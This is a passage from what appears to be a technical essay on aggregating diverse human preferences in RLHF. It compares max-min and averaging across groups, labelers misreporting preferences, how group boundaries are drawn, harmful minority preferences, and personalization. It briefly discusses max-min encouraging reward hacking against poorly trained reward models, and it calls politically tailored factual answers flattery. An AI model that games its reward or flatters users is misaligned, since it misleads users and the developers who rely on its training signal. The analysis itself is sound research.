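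All these results assume one true reward, so the experiments can compare the policy with a trusted judge. Groups can disagree without any of them being wrong, so there is no single judge to compare with, and ensemble results comparing the minimum with the mean don't show which is fairer between groups. The theorem about averaging doesn't transfer either, because averaging over more groups gives a better estimate of the population's mean reward, which may not suit any of them.

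Max-min over groups could encourage reward hacking, because it optimizes hardest against the reward model of the worst-off group, which may also be the model trained on the least data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage from an inaccurate reward depends exponentially on the size of the error divided by the strength of the KL penalty, so concentrating on the least accurate model is risky. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether max-min has this effect with groups of people.

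A developer could train an ensemble for each group, combine the scores within each group to reduce error, and then take the minimum across groups. But combining the scores within each group pessimistically biases the minimum toward groups with less data. Suppose two groups both have an estimated reward of 0.6, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.10 because the second has less data. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.56 and 0.40, so the minimum selects the second group even though the estimates are equal. Using the mean within each group avoids this bias.

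### Misreporting preferences

If the policy favors whoever seems worst off, people have a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes gain by reporting false preferences. Their counterexample has two labelers and two responses, with the reward levels fixed by known features of the responses.

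| | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler one, true reward | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Labeler two, true reward | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Labeler one, false report in the paper | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeler one, stronger false report | −0.25 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the policy always chooses A and both labelers get 0.5. The paper concludes that the policy switches to B if labeler one falsely reports a reward of 0 for A, but this is true only if the policy must commit to one response. A policy that can randomize would choose B 57% of the time, which gives labeler one 0.64. In the last row, which is added here, labeler one also reports a low reward for B. The policy then always chooses B, so labeler one gets 0.75 and labeler two falls to 0.375.

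How a group can gain by lying depends on how the developer compares the groups. In the earlier example of label noise, noisy answers helped group two when the developer used the fitted rewards directly, so its members could gain by answering some questions at random. If the developer compared regret instead, random answers would hurt them, but exaggerating would help. Making their preferences look twice as strong would raise their true reward from 0.60 to 0.71.

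Averaging isn't immune. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeler makes the average reward almost worthless by claiming a strong taste for a feature that nobody actually cares about. They also show that full protection is expensive. Any strategyproof method must, in the worst case, deliver at most 1/k of the best possible average reward for k labelers. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which says that with three or more options a strategyproof rule either always follows one fixed voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options. (Random rules can only mix these two types.)

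One proposed compromise estimates each labeler's weight on every feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat off. A labeler already on one side of the median can't move it by exaggerating further in that direction. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each labeler supplies more comparisons, provided the policy can adjust each feature independently.

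The median also removes the protection that max-min was meant to provide. Suppose 80% of labelers mildly like a feature (weight 0.1) and 20% strongly dislike it (weight −1). The average weight is −0.12, so even a policy trained on the plain average would avoid the feature. The median is 0.1, so a policy trained on the median would add as much of it as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best average reward as the number of labelers grows, but the supporting lemma assumes that the median approaches the mean. That assumption holds for symmetric distributions but fails in this example, however many labelers there are.

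It is unclear how much strategic reporting matters in practice. Paid annotators usually don't know how a developer will combine their choices, and one member of a large group has little influence on the group's reward model. The risk is greater when the feedback comes from the public, or when a group has so few annotators that two or three could shift its reward model by coordinating.

### Where one group ends and another begins

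Under max-min, splitting a group into two halves with the same preferences leaves the minimum unchanged, whereas a rule that weights each group equally, such as a plain average over groups, would double that group's influence. If the two halves have different preferences, the split can change the max-min outcome.

Suppose group two consists of two halves. Response C gives group one 0.6 and the halves 1.0 and 0.2, so group two's average is also 0.6. Response D gives everyone 0.5. Max-min selects C if the developer recognizes two groups. If the developer treats the halves as separate groups, it selects D, because C leaves one of them at 0.2, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Group one and the first half would want the developer to recognize two groups, and the second half would want three.

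A high group average can hide members who are poorly served. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and a group averages 0.8, up to a fifth of its members may receive 0. Dividing groups more finely exposes such cases. For any given policy, it can lower the minimum but never raise it, since a group's average is never below that of its worst-off part. RMOD's worst-case reward also fell as the number of objectives grew. But smaller groups have less data. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so a survey of 15,000 people would have an average of about 15 people in each, and the lowest estimated reward would mostly reflect chance.

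One alternative is to drop the groups and protect the worst-off tenth of individual raters. *DARC* is similar in that it works without group labels. Dropping the groups avoids arguments about group boundaries, but it brings back the weakness that *DORO* documented, because careless and mistaken raters will be overrepresented in the lowest tenth. Without groups, it is also harder to tell the people affected whom the method protects.

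### Preferences a model shouldn't satisfy

The max-min objective does not account for why a group's reward is low. Suppose 1% of users want help with harassing people and everyone else wants the model to refuse. If refusing gives the majority a reward of 1 and the minority 0, and complying does the reverse, the optimal max-min policy without a KL penalty complies half the time. A policy that maximizes the population-weighted average reward always refuses. The average also includes harmful preferences, but only in proportion to the number of people who hold them.

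Forbidding the harmful response doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the model must refuse on one prompt, and on a second, equally common prompt the groups disagree about something harmless, again with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the objective maximizes the lower of the two groups' average rewards across both prompts, the policy always chooses group two's preferred response on the second prompt. This compensates group two for the refusal on the first, so the group gains influence over unrelated answers because it wanted an unacceptable one.

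Measuring regret against the best *permitted* policy avoids this compensation. No permitted policy gives group two more than 0 on the first prompt, so the refusal causes it no regret, and the policy splits the second prompt evenly. Another option is to restrict the rewards to qualities that any group may reasonably demand, such as whether its members can understand an answer or whether the answer is accurate for their country. This is closer to Rawls's use of maximin for basic goods.

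Both remedies require someone to decide which responses or preferences to exclude, and that decision can't be derived from the reward models. It is easy to get wrong, since a majority may regard a minority's legitimate wishes as harmful. With labeled groups, the decision is at least visible. When groups are inferred by clustering, people with harmful aims may share a cluster with people who merely like blunt answers, and excluding the cluster would mean ignoring the preferences of both.

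### Personalization

Many of these drawbacks come from serving everyone with one policy. If each group or user has its own policy, nobody has to give up reward for anybody else, and the alignment gap from the impossibility theorem becomes zero in principle. Groups also have little reason to misreport their preferences, since their feedback affects only their own policy. The gain from separate policies can be modest, though, as it was in the coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues.

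Personalization requires knowing a user's type, which is often unobservable. Shirali and colleagues give this as a reason for studying a single policy. Misidentifying a user can leave them worse off than a shared compromise would. Suppose a user who gets the right group's policy receives a reward of 1, one who gets the wrong policy receives 0, and a compromise would give everyone 0.6. Personalization then yields a higher average reward only if the system identifies users correctly more than 60% of the time. In the earlier clustering example, an annotator from a cluster with a 20% share was assigned only a 57% probability of belonging to it after five choices. Members of small groups may therefore do worse under personalization than under a decent compromise, even while the average user does better.

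Worst-case aggregation also requires enough data and computation. Shirali and colleagues note that separate reward models take substantial computation to train and substantial storage. A small group's own model is noisy, and pooling its data with other groups' data to reduce the noise brings back some of the majority's influence.

Some answers shouldn't vary with the reader. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as cases where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual preference. Adapting factual claims to a user's politics is flattery, and adapting answers to a demographic label may be stereotyping. Personalization also serves harmful preferences more fully than any compromise would, unless shared limits apply to every version. Personalization can't help when several groups read the same text, such as a public notice or a summary for a divided committee.

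A developer can combine the approaches by personalizing tone, length and level of detail while keeping facts and safety limits the same for everyone. New users and users the system can't assign to a group still need a default policy, and the developer has to choose whether that policy maximizes the average reward, the minimum reward or a compromise between them.
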